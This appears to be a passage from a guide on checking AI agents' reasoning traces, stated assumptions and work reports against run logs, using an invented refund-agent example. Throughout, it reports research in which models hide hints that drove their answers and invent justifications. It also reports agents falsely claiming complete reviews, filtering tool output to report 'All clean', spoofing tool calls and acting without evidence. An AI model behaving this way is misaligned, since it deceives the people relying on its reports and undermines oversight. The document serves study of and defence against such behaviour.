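Nobody at PocketOS knew the true cause of the deletion, so they had nothing to check the confession against. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cause themselves. Using a method from Turpin and colleagues (2023), they add a hint about the answer to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

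In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with two models that write reasoning traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In one example, Claude answered D to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers added made-up metadata that gave C as the answer, Claude switched to C without mentioning the metadata in its trace.

There were six kinds of hint. One cited an authority, such as a Stanford professor, and another made it look as though the model had already given a particular answer. A third placed the answer in metadata, a fourth in a visual pattern, and a fifth in the code that would grade the question. The sixth was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

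When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the more worrying hints, which included the unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. So the results don't support a general rule that models leave out compromising information more often than harmless information, or less often. The traces that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length doesn't show whether it is complete.

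These rates make silence weak evidence. Suppose the shop looks at 200 refunds to customers who threatened a chargeback, and suppose that the threat caused 100 of them. Suppose also that the model mentions the threat in 25% of the refunds that it caused and in none of the others. Then 175 traces don't mention the threat, and it was nevertheless the cause in 75 of those, or 43%. Reading a trace with no mention of the threat would lower the employee's estimate only from 50% to 43%. (The 25% comes from quiz questions, and the rate for a refund agent could be very different.)

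A mention isn't proof either. The model might note the threat while going through the customer's message and then decide on other grounds.

The Anthropic team tried to raise the disclosure rate by training Claude on hard maths and programming problems, which would make it rely more on its trace. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The team also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they disclosed it less than 2% of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

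The researchers acknowledge that quiz questions with planted answers are unlike most of what agents do. Both models also date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six categories of hint, and found that disclosure varies systematically with the model's design, its training and the type of hint. This is a good reason not to quote 25% as the honesty rate of AI models in general. A figure for one model and one kind of hint is weak evidence of how often the shop's agent would mention a chargeback threat.

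### Tasks that require written steps

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that these experiments make traces look less useful than they are, because the hints were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect the hint in its trace. METR suggests thinking of the trace as scratch paper, which should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

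To test this, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. It kept only problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, a fake record of a software change gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured whether each model could work out each clue without writing any reasoning.

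METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not work out that way. It found only three in which the trace plausibly contained neither the model's steps nor any mention of the clue.

This is a strong result, but it depends on what METR counted as a success. A trace passed if it showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. METR gives the example of a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it had seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This trace passes because it shows how the model got 23, even though it gives a false reason for doing that calculation. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were complex.

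METR also tested whether a reader could tell that something was wrong without an explicit admission in the trace. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It caught about 99% even when the clues were trivial, so a reader can detect the use of a clue from a trace that doesn't mention it. One possible sign is an abrupt change of answer, as in Anthropic's reward experiment, where a trace contained reasoning for one answer and then suddenly switched to another.

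The models often ignored the clues, so METR added what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have led the models to mention the clues more often, so these figures call for some caution.

METR's argument also applies poorly to the refund decision. To split a large refund into several payments that stay below an approval limit, the agent would have to plan and do some arithmetic, and METR's results suggest that much of this would appear in the trace. Giving in to a threat requires no planning or arithmetic. A detector would also have less evidence, because a maths answer without a derivation looks suspicious, while "the parcel is lost, so I'll refund it" is a complete argument whether or not the threat influenced the decision.

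Even a detector as accurate as METR's would produce many false alarms if the problem were rare. Suppose threats caused 100 of 10,000 refunds. The detector would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag 3.8% of the other 9,900, or about 376. Only about one flag in five would be correct. The shop could still use the detector to choose which refunds to investigate if it had access to the traces. Most users of hosted models don't have that access.

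### How people read reasoning text

In the invented trace, "Carrier has it as lost" comes first, then the threat, then "Refund it". The text doesn't show which sentence led to the refund. Most readers would probably pick the carrier's report because it matches the shop's rule and makes a sensible story.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) examines this kind of mistake. The researchers intervened on individual steps of reasoning texts to measure their effects, and compared the results with people's reading of the same texts. As the title indicates, people often misunderstood how the reasoning worked. A trace can therefore contain the real cause and still mislead a reader who picks out a different sentence as the cause.

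People also often find a model's explanation convincing when its answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found this, and they warn that it can make errors harder to notice. The shop faces this risk with the next customer, whose parcel is in transit. If the agent pays and then explains that the parcel "appears to be lost", a busy employee may not check the carrier's report.

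*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, 2026) concludes that people should stop asking models to give reasons for their outputs, and that training in the use of AI should warn against it. Lack worries that readers mistake fluent text for understanding and let the system decide for them. But Lack calls the evidence that people defer in this way anecdotal, which is weak support for such a broad recommendation.

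Herrewijnen and colleagues would keep the explanations and have people evaluate them as arguments. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes a related approach, with reasoning text designed to help users check and correct answers to maths problems. The text can help even if it is unrelated to how the model found the answer, because users can redo the arithmetic.

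The two positions differ mainly on whether people will check the agent's explanation. Lack's advice makes sense for someone who will read it without checking. But an employee who will open the carrier's report loses nothing by asking, because the agent's answer includes a specific fact to look up.

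## Asking for assumptions before the agent acts

The shop employee could have asked for the agent's reasons before the refund instead of afterwards, when the agent can produce a reason that fits the result. Asking first would also have given the employee a chance to stop the refund, and to compare the agent's stated reasons with what it did next.

The reports agents write after finishing a task are often wrong, even about simple facts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026), agents asked to review sets of files left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports on those runs, 80.4% either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

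Asking in advance also helps users who can't see the reasoning trace, because the assumptions appear in the model's ordinary output. But the stated assumptions, like a trace, may leave out what produces the action.

### Four parts of a checkable assumption

An assumption here is something the agent treats as true without confirming it. For an assumption to be easy to check, the agent needs to state it as a specific claim that is either true or false, and to say where the claim came from, how to check it, and what the agent will do differently if it is false.

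Suppose the refund agent pauses after the carrier's reply at step 3 and lists two assumptions before it pays.

| Part | Assumption about finality | Assumption about the status |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The carrier's status is final. | The carrier's status is "lost". |
| Source | None. The carrier's reply doesn't mention it. | The carrier's reply at step 3 |
| How to check | Read the carrier's guide to its statuses. | Query the carrier again. |
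| If false | "I would wait for a final status." | "I would not refund if it said delivered." |

A vague assumption, such as "I am assuming that the information provided is accurate," would fit any refund. It gives the employee nothing to look up and doesn't commit the agent to anything.

The employee can check the carrier's guide to see whether the status is final. If the guide says the carrier keeps searching for ten days after marking a parcel lost, the assumption is false, and the shop can decide whether to wait. The empty source was a useful warning because the agent had received the status "lost" but no information about whether it could change.

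"I would not refund if it said delivered" is different because it is a commitment about a case that hasn't happened, so there is nothing to look up. The shop can test it later by changing the carrier's reply to "delivered", as the section on changing the facts explains.

This commitment doesn't cover the next customer, whose parcel is in transit, or mention the chargeback threat. A more useful version would be "I would refuse a late order for every status except lost, whatever the customer threatens." If it then paid the next customer, the shop would know the agent had broken its commitment.

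An agent's correct answer to "what would you do if" is weak evidence of what it will do. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a test called SafeActBench from tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Three agents judged at least 95% of one set of cases correctly when they only had to say whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. When they had to investigate the same cases and act, they completed at most 52% correctly. Acting against their own judgment doesn't explain the whole gap, because acting also required the agents to gather the evidence and get every detail right.

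### What each kind of check costs

A user who wants a say before the agent acts has four main options.

| What the user asks for | When the agent waits | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of assumptions | Only if the user requires approval | Read the list and check the important items |
| A plan for approval | Once at the start, and again if the plan changes | Judge whether the steps make sense |
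| Clarifying questions | At every question | Find and give the answer |
| A stop before irreversible actions | Before each such action | Check the facts behind the action |

A list of assumptions delays the work least because the agent can write it and carry on. But the list can't prevent mistakes if nobody reads it until the work is finished.

Approving a plan takes one interruption and makes sense for long jobs, where a wrong direction can waste hours. It would help little in the refund case, where the plan would probably be to look up the order, query the carrier and refund if the parcel is lost. The employee would approve that plan whether or not the agent was going to follow the last step.

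Clarifying questions can take too much time. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, argue that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Fewer questions can work just as well, though. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about programming tasks matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. A simulated user answered the questions, so the study doesn't show how much time real people would have saved.

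Agents should stop for approval before irreversible actions such as payments and deletions. At PocketOS, this would have given someone a chance to refuse to let the agent delete the database. The stop should be part of the agent program, because an instruction to wait for approval is only text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it.

Stopping before every payment would be wasteful, so it makes sense for an agent to ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing instructions, finds that current agents have no reliable way of doing this. The shop can work out for itself when a check is worthwhile. Suppose one late refund in 20 is wrong, and a two-minute check costs $1 of an employee's time and always catches the mistake. On a $480 order, the check prevents an average loss of $24. On a $15 order, it prevents an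 average loss of 75 cents, which is less than the check costs, so the shop should let the agent pay without asking.

### Assumptions that stay off the list

The employee can check only what the agent lists, and the most important assumption may be missing, for example because the employee asked too early. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues had annotators create three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human about anything unclear. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

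The refund agent has the same problem at step 1. It hasn't queried the carrier yet, so it can't list an assumption about whether the carrier's status is final. The best time to ask is after step 3, when the agent has collected its information but hasn't issued the refund. In a longer job, the user would have to ask again before each irreversible action.

Agents often guess even after looking around. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information from the start, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents almost never solve without asking, so guessing should do less damage in everyday work. Newer models have also come out since.

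Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, behave similarly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took detailed research questions and removed information that real users tend to leave out, such as the population or the technical terms. When they removed all of it at once, the three agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. The agents asked the user for clarification in at most 18% of runs.

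The resulting reports can look sound. One question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score for answering the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the experiment, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the citations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

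Agents also guess when they fill in tool calls. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. A refund agent that did this might invent an order number.

Telling the agent to raise its uncertainties may produce only boilerplate. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a written instruction either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose a training method as the remedy, so they have some interest in showing that instructions aren't enough. The four-part form makes boilerplate easier to spot but doesn't prevent it, because a model can fill in all four parts for something trivial, such as the spelling of the customer's name. It may help to ask for only the two or three assumptions that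 would change the action if they were false.

### Checking the evidence before the action

The employee can also ignore the list and check what the agent has found out. If the agent is about to pay without having queried the carrier, the payment is premature, whatever assumptions the agent has stated.

SafeActBench applies this test automatically. Each case specifies the facts an agent must establish before it acts, and a program checks the tool calls and their results. The facts must be about the same thing the agent acts on. For example, an agent fails if it looks up one $49.99 charge and then refunds a different charge for the same amount, even if the customer who received the refund was owed the money.

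Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two agent programs. In tasks that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the runs that attempted an action did so before the agent had all the required evidence. When the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations of model and program got the action right at least 93% of the time. Most of the failures therefore came from missing evidence, which a person could catch if the agent stopped before acting and the person asked to see the evidence.

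The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 of these tasks and reran three of the agents. The agents still acted in 66 of the 129 runs. In 65 of those 66, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. This is like the shop's agent querying the carrier, getting no status and paying anyway.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this test shows only what information an agent had, not what the model relied on. The refund agent would pass even if the chargeback threat had determined its decision.

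*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SAVER, that audits the agent's written reasoning instead. SAVER has a model reason about the same question in several styles and selects a varied set of the results. An auditor then looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, unmet preconditions and circular arguments. The system rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds nothing more to correct. In one example of faulty reasoning, a model reaches the right answer, "Animorphs", by assuming without evidence that a phrase comes from a particular book.

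SAVER improved accuracy modestly. On questions that require information from several sources, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer 43.7% of the time with SAVER and 38.3% with ordinary written reasoning. An existing method based on debate reached 43.1%. The tests covered answering questions and checking claims, so they don't show how well an audit would work before a payment. The audit could flag "the status is final" as unsupported, but it couldn't flag an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

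### When the agent departs from its plan

Approving a plan is less useful if the agent then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans for web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. The agent program included each model's plan in the context but didn't make the model follow it. The agents carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task.

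Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 59% of its plans with four or five steps and 5% of those with more than ten. Some decline is expected, because a single missed step counts as a failure. An agent with a 90% chance of following each step would follow a whole five-step plan 59% of the time and a twelve-step plan 28% of the time. But 5% is well below 28%, so length seems to cause additional trouble.

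Agents also skip steps in plans they are given. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), researchers gave programming agents a standard plan, and most of the agents skipped the step of reproducing the bug.

An agent sometimes has good reason to depart from its plan. If the shop's agent plans to issue a refund and then learns that the parcel has arrived, it should abandon the plan. But the employee approved only the old plan, so the agent should have to stop and ask again.

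The agent program can enforce some of this. When Oota and colleagues replaced the general-purpose loop with software designed for each type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on one set of programming tasks. The version that did best on the household tasks tries several plans and picks the most promising result, so the extra attempts may explain part of that gain. The shop needs only a few lines of ordinary code that block the refund tool until the carrier has replied.

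### When the request changes the behaviour

When the shop asks the agent to state its assumptions, the request and the answer both become part of the context, so they can affect what the agent does next. They may make the agent more careful, which the shop would probably welcome. But the agent wasn't asked for its assumptions before it issued yesterday's refunds, so what the shop learns this way may not explain them.

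The effect of an added sentence is hard to predict. In the SafeActBench runs with a missing record, Lin and colleagues tested a version in which the person making the request claimed to have already checked the record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs in which the agents acted fell from 66 to 22, although such a claim might be expected to reassure them. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect on any of the three agents. Neither sentence asked for assumptions, so the results don't show whether asking for them would make an agent more or less likely to act.

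Wen and colleagues found that research agents that stated an assumption and carried on usually lost more answer quality than agents that noticed nothing wrong. But the agents decided for themselves when to state an assumption. They may have done so mainly when a question was especially unclear, and therefore harder to answer anyway, so the finding doesn't show that stating assumptions makes the work worse.

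The shop can avoid this problem by asking for assumptions on a randomly chosen half of its late orders and comparing refund rates between the two halves. If the agent refunded 30% of several hundred orders with the request and 45% of a similar number without it, the request would almost certainly be changing the agent's decisions.

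## Recording a run and checking the agent's report against it

When the shop asks its agent for assumptions, reasons or a summary of its work, the answer is more text from the model, so the employee needs evidence from another source to check it. The best source is the run record, the agent program's log of a single run. The employee can use it to answer many questions about what the agent saw and did, but only if the shop decided what to log before the run.

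### What to record

Each item in the record answers a different question later.

| What to record | Question it answers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context at every step, after any shortening | What information did the model have when it decided? | At step 4, the rule, the complaint, the threat, the order's details and "lost" |
| The model's version and settings | Which model made the decision? | The version that produced the refund request |
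| The model's outputs | What did the model write, and what did it ask the program to do? | The refund request and the reply to the customer |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and raw results | What did the agent do, and what came back? | An order lookup, a carrier query and a payment |
| Subagents' records | Did another agent do part of the work? | None |
| The state of outside systems before and after | Did the action have the effect that the tool reported? | One new $480 refund in the shop's accounts |

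If the agent program shortens the history, it should log the shortened version, because that is what the model received. If the provider's servers remove old tool results, the program has no copy of the final text, but it can log the provider's notice of how much the servers cleared.

Subagents are separate runs of a model that do part of a job and report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues had agents review sets of files, and Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs without being told to. The agent programs stored the subagents' activity in different ways, so the researchers had to collect those records and merge them with the main agent's. Otherwise, a true report that a file had been read would have looked false whenever only a subagent had read it.

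The state of outside systems matters because a tool's result can be wrong, as in Hutter and Pradel's test, where edits never reached the files. A refund tool could fail this way too, so the shop should compare its payment records from before and after the run. This would also show whether the agent had paid the refund twice.

### Who writes the record

The agent program carries out the tool calls, so it can log each one as it happens without relying on the model's account. The shop could tell the model to keep its own log, but that would be one more report to check, because a model can write "queried the carrier" whether or not it made the query.

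The agent also shouldn't be able to change the log. Many programming agents can run any command on a computer, which often lets them edit any file there. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is safest for the agent program to send each log entry to a separate system that the agent cannot reach. This also protects the log from accidents like the one at PocketOS, where the agent would have deleted any log stored on the same volume as the backups.

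People can also tamper with a record, perhaps to hide an expensive mistake. A common protection is to calculate a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and include it in the next entry. If someone later changes the carrier's reply at step 3, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in step 4. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the shop should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. These measures don't detect entries that the agent program logged incorrectly.

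### A common format for records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for logging their activity, so that different tools can read the same logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets standard names for the details of a call to a model, and a companion page, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, extends the format to agents. Huo and colleagues write that companies have begun to adopt these conventions.

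The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to their own repository, according to a notice titled *Moved*. The older copy labels nearly all the AI fields as in development. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, described the conventions as a common vocabulary but not yet a finished format.

A log can follow the conventions and still be almost useless for checking an agent's report. For the model call at step 4 of the refund run, the required and recommended fields would look roughly like this, with invented values.

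```
gen_ai.operation.name            chat
gen_ai.provider.name             example-provider
gen_ai.request.model             example-model
gen_ai.response.model            example-model-2026-08
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens        2000
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens       60
gen_ai.response.finish_reasons   ["tool_call"]
```

The shop could use this to work out what the call cost and which model answered. The carrier's reply, the chargeback threat and the refund amount are all missing. They go in the fields for input and output messages, which are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless a programmer switches them on. The agent's standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools are opt-in too. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and advises against logging the tool descriptions by default because they can be long.

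Turning on message recording may not be enough, because the conventions let logging software filter or shorten the messages. If the software cut every message after 500 characters, it could remove a chargeback threat from the end of a long complaint. Someone reading the log might then conclude that the model had never seen the threat.

The two model fields can differ. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613". If a provider moves a general name like "gpt-4" to a newer version, only the second field changes. The provider field is less reliable because the software fills it in according to its "best knowledge", and some services pass requests on to other companies' models.

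### What EU law requires

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, "high-risk" AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

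These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

Even then, the Act will not guarantee a record like the one in the table above. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs are for without specifying their contents in detail. An agent that handles a shop's refunds is probably not high-risk, so keeping such a record would be the shop's choice.

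### Size and sensitive data

A token is about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words per minute, a person would need a little over an hour to read the shortest of the average runs mentioned earlier (23,000 tokens) and about 60 hours to read the longest (1.2 million tokens).

A run of 1.2 million tokens takes up only about 5 megabytes, roughly as much as one photo. But a program that saves the full context at every step will store the same text many times. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens. The final context is 100,000 tokens long, but the 40 saved contexts add up to about 2 million. The program can avoid this by saving only what changed at each step, as long as it can rebuild the exact context later.

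Finding the relevant part is harder. Huo and colleagues point out that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them unrelated to any particular failure, so the shop's employee should be able to search it by order number, tool and step.

The refund record contains a customer's name, address and complaint, and a programming agent's record may contain passwords. SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between programmers and their agents, was run through one program to remove personal information and another to remove passwords and similar credentials before its release.

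Removing details can also remove evidence. If the shop replaced every order number with "[removed]", nobody could confirm that the agent had refunded the same order it had looked up. The shop could instead replace each number with its own code and use that code wherever the number appears.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose the agent writes this report after the refund.

> The order is 41 days old and the carrier has marked the parcel as lost. I reviewed the customer's past refunds and found nothing unusual. The customer has received $480. I issued the refund because the parcel was lost.

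The record contains three tool calls. Each line below gives the step, the tool, what the agent sent and what came back.

```
2  get_order       order=A1042              price=480, age_days=41
3  carrier_status  parcel=P7731             status=lost
4  issue_refund    order=A1042, amount=480  result=accepted
```

To check the report, the employee splits it into single claims, finds the part of the record that would support each one, and gives each claim one of four verdicts.

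| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The order is 41 days old. | The order lookup returned 41 days. | Supported |
| The carrier has marked the parcel as lost. | The carrier query returned "lost". | Supported |
| The agent reviewed the customer's past refunds. | No step looked them up. | Contradicted |
| The customer has received $480. | The payment system accepted the refund. | Broader than the evidence |
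| The agent issued the refund because the parcel was lost. | "Lost" was in the context, along with the threat. | Undecidable |

A missing entry contradicts a claim only if the record is complete. Before concluding that the agent invented the review, the employee should check whether it could have seen the customer's past refunds some other way, such as in the order lookup's results or through a subagent. In this run, the lookup returned only the price and the age, and there were no subagents. The tool descriptions are worth logging too, because they show that the agent had no tool for looking up past refunds.

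The claim about the $480 is a milder problem. The payment system accepted the refund, but the money may take days to reach the customer's bank. The employee only needs to narrow the claim to "the payment system has accepted a $480 refund".

This check takes a few minutes because the employee opens only the entries relevant to a claim. Splitting the report into separate claims also helps because the age and the carrier's status are both correct, and a reader who checked only those might trust the false claim too.

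A false claim in the report can also cause mistakes after the run ends. If the shop saves the report in the customer's file, the next agent to handle a complaint may read that somebody has already reviewed the past refunds, and so not review them.

### False claims in programmers' sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), at Peking University and Microsoft, made a similar comparison with real work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They began with cases from SWE-chat conversations in which a user had challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent had then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could tell from the records what was wrong with 339 of these claims, and sorted them into four categories.

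| Category | Share of claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported that a plugin should start normally, but it had tested the plugin only with a stand-in for the real program. It hung when the user tried it. | Which results did the agent establish, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, although it had added only four. | What number or result is in the record? |
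| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent stated as fact that one component was silencing the audio, but its tests hadn't isolated that component. | What rules out the other possible causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. | Does the evidence belong to this version? |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

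In many of these cases the agent had done real work, and some of the evidence looked reassuring. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Checking the test results would not have revealed the mistake. The user noticed it only because the original request still showed a conflict.

Agents can also discard evidence before anyone sees it. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". That left one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. The agent's command would have removed any such messages from the result saved in the run record. An employee who reads a result should therefore also read the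 command that produced it.

Another 56 of the claims where the agent admitted a problem, about one in seven, stayed undecided because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time. Models tend to agree with the people they talk to, so an admission needs checking like any other claim.

These cases can't show how common false claims are, because they depend on a user noticing the problem and the agent admitting it. To measure that, Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports, each from a different randomly sampled session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it was broader than the evidence, but not merely because the agent had run no test.

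The true figure for these 435 reports could be higher, because the researchers counted a report as having no unfaithful claim if its doubtful claims could not be settled either way. The figure could also be quite different for other code, such as private company code, because SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs.

### Using a model to check the claims

Checking every report by hand would take a lot of time, so Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do it. The detector receives a complete report and the record of the work that preceded it. It picks out the claims that the record could support or refute, compares each with it, and returns a verdict with the evidence. The four categories guide what it looks for. Its input excludes the later conversation, where the user might have pointed out the mistake.

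For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. For 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple question. An F1 score combines the percentage of the detector's flags that are correct with the percentage of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 97.21% on the faithful claims, which are more common and easier to recognise, and 88.91% on the unfaithful ones. The score for unfaithful claims is more relevant to a user who wants to find them,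 and FaithDetector still missed 63 of the 484.

One of the researchers labelled the claims and another verified the labels, which is weaker than having two people label them independently. The same team designed the categories and the detector, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. So the 93.06% measures how well FaithDetector agrees with this team's judgments, and it might score lower against someone else's.

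Some of the judgments are debatable. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim as supported because the file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent never checked that the file was there. A cautious employee might insist on that check before a payment but not before a minor edit.

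### Gaps that the report doesn't mention

Splitting a report into claims can't reveal what the report leaves out. OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, shows how serious such omissions can be. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files for each job fitted in every model's context window, and the researchers asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

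To tell from the record which files an agent had opened, the researchers found the lines that occurred in only one file. They counted a file as read if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. This standard is generous, since an agent could meet it by reading one such line in each file. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had read.

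| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two rows make up the 80.4% of incomplete reviews whose reports were misleading. In the 213 runs in the second row, the report didn't mention the unread files but made no false claim of completeness, so an employee could check every claim and still not learn about the gap. The type of misleading report varied by model. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and never left a gap unmentioned. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 54.

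The employee can find such gaps by starting from the request, rather than the report, and comparing it with the record. If the shop had asked for a review of ten complaint files, the employee would look in the record for evidence that the agent opened each one.

To see whether the unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the lines needed to spot them but only 1.8% when they hadn't, so the extra misses came from the unread lines rather than the false claim.

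Agents that admitted to an incomplete review did the worst, missing 76.8% of defects, but anyone who read their reports would know to look further. An honest report can therefore be a sign of poor work, and a company that scores its agents on how complete their reports sound would reward misleading reports.

In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. The record of those runs would support the claim "I opened every file" but not "I reviewed every file."

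Using subagents didn't solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, agents opened every file in more runs when they were required to use subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Five jobs are also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general.

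### Claims of completion in AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked programming agents to build other agents from scratch, add features to existing ones, or improve an agent's score on a test. For the first and third tasks, they compared the programming agents' final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 reports on improved agents. In all nine, the programming agent said the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the reports in which it acknowledged partial failure.

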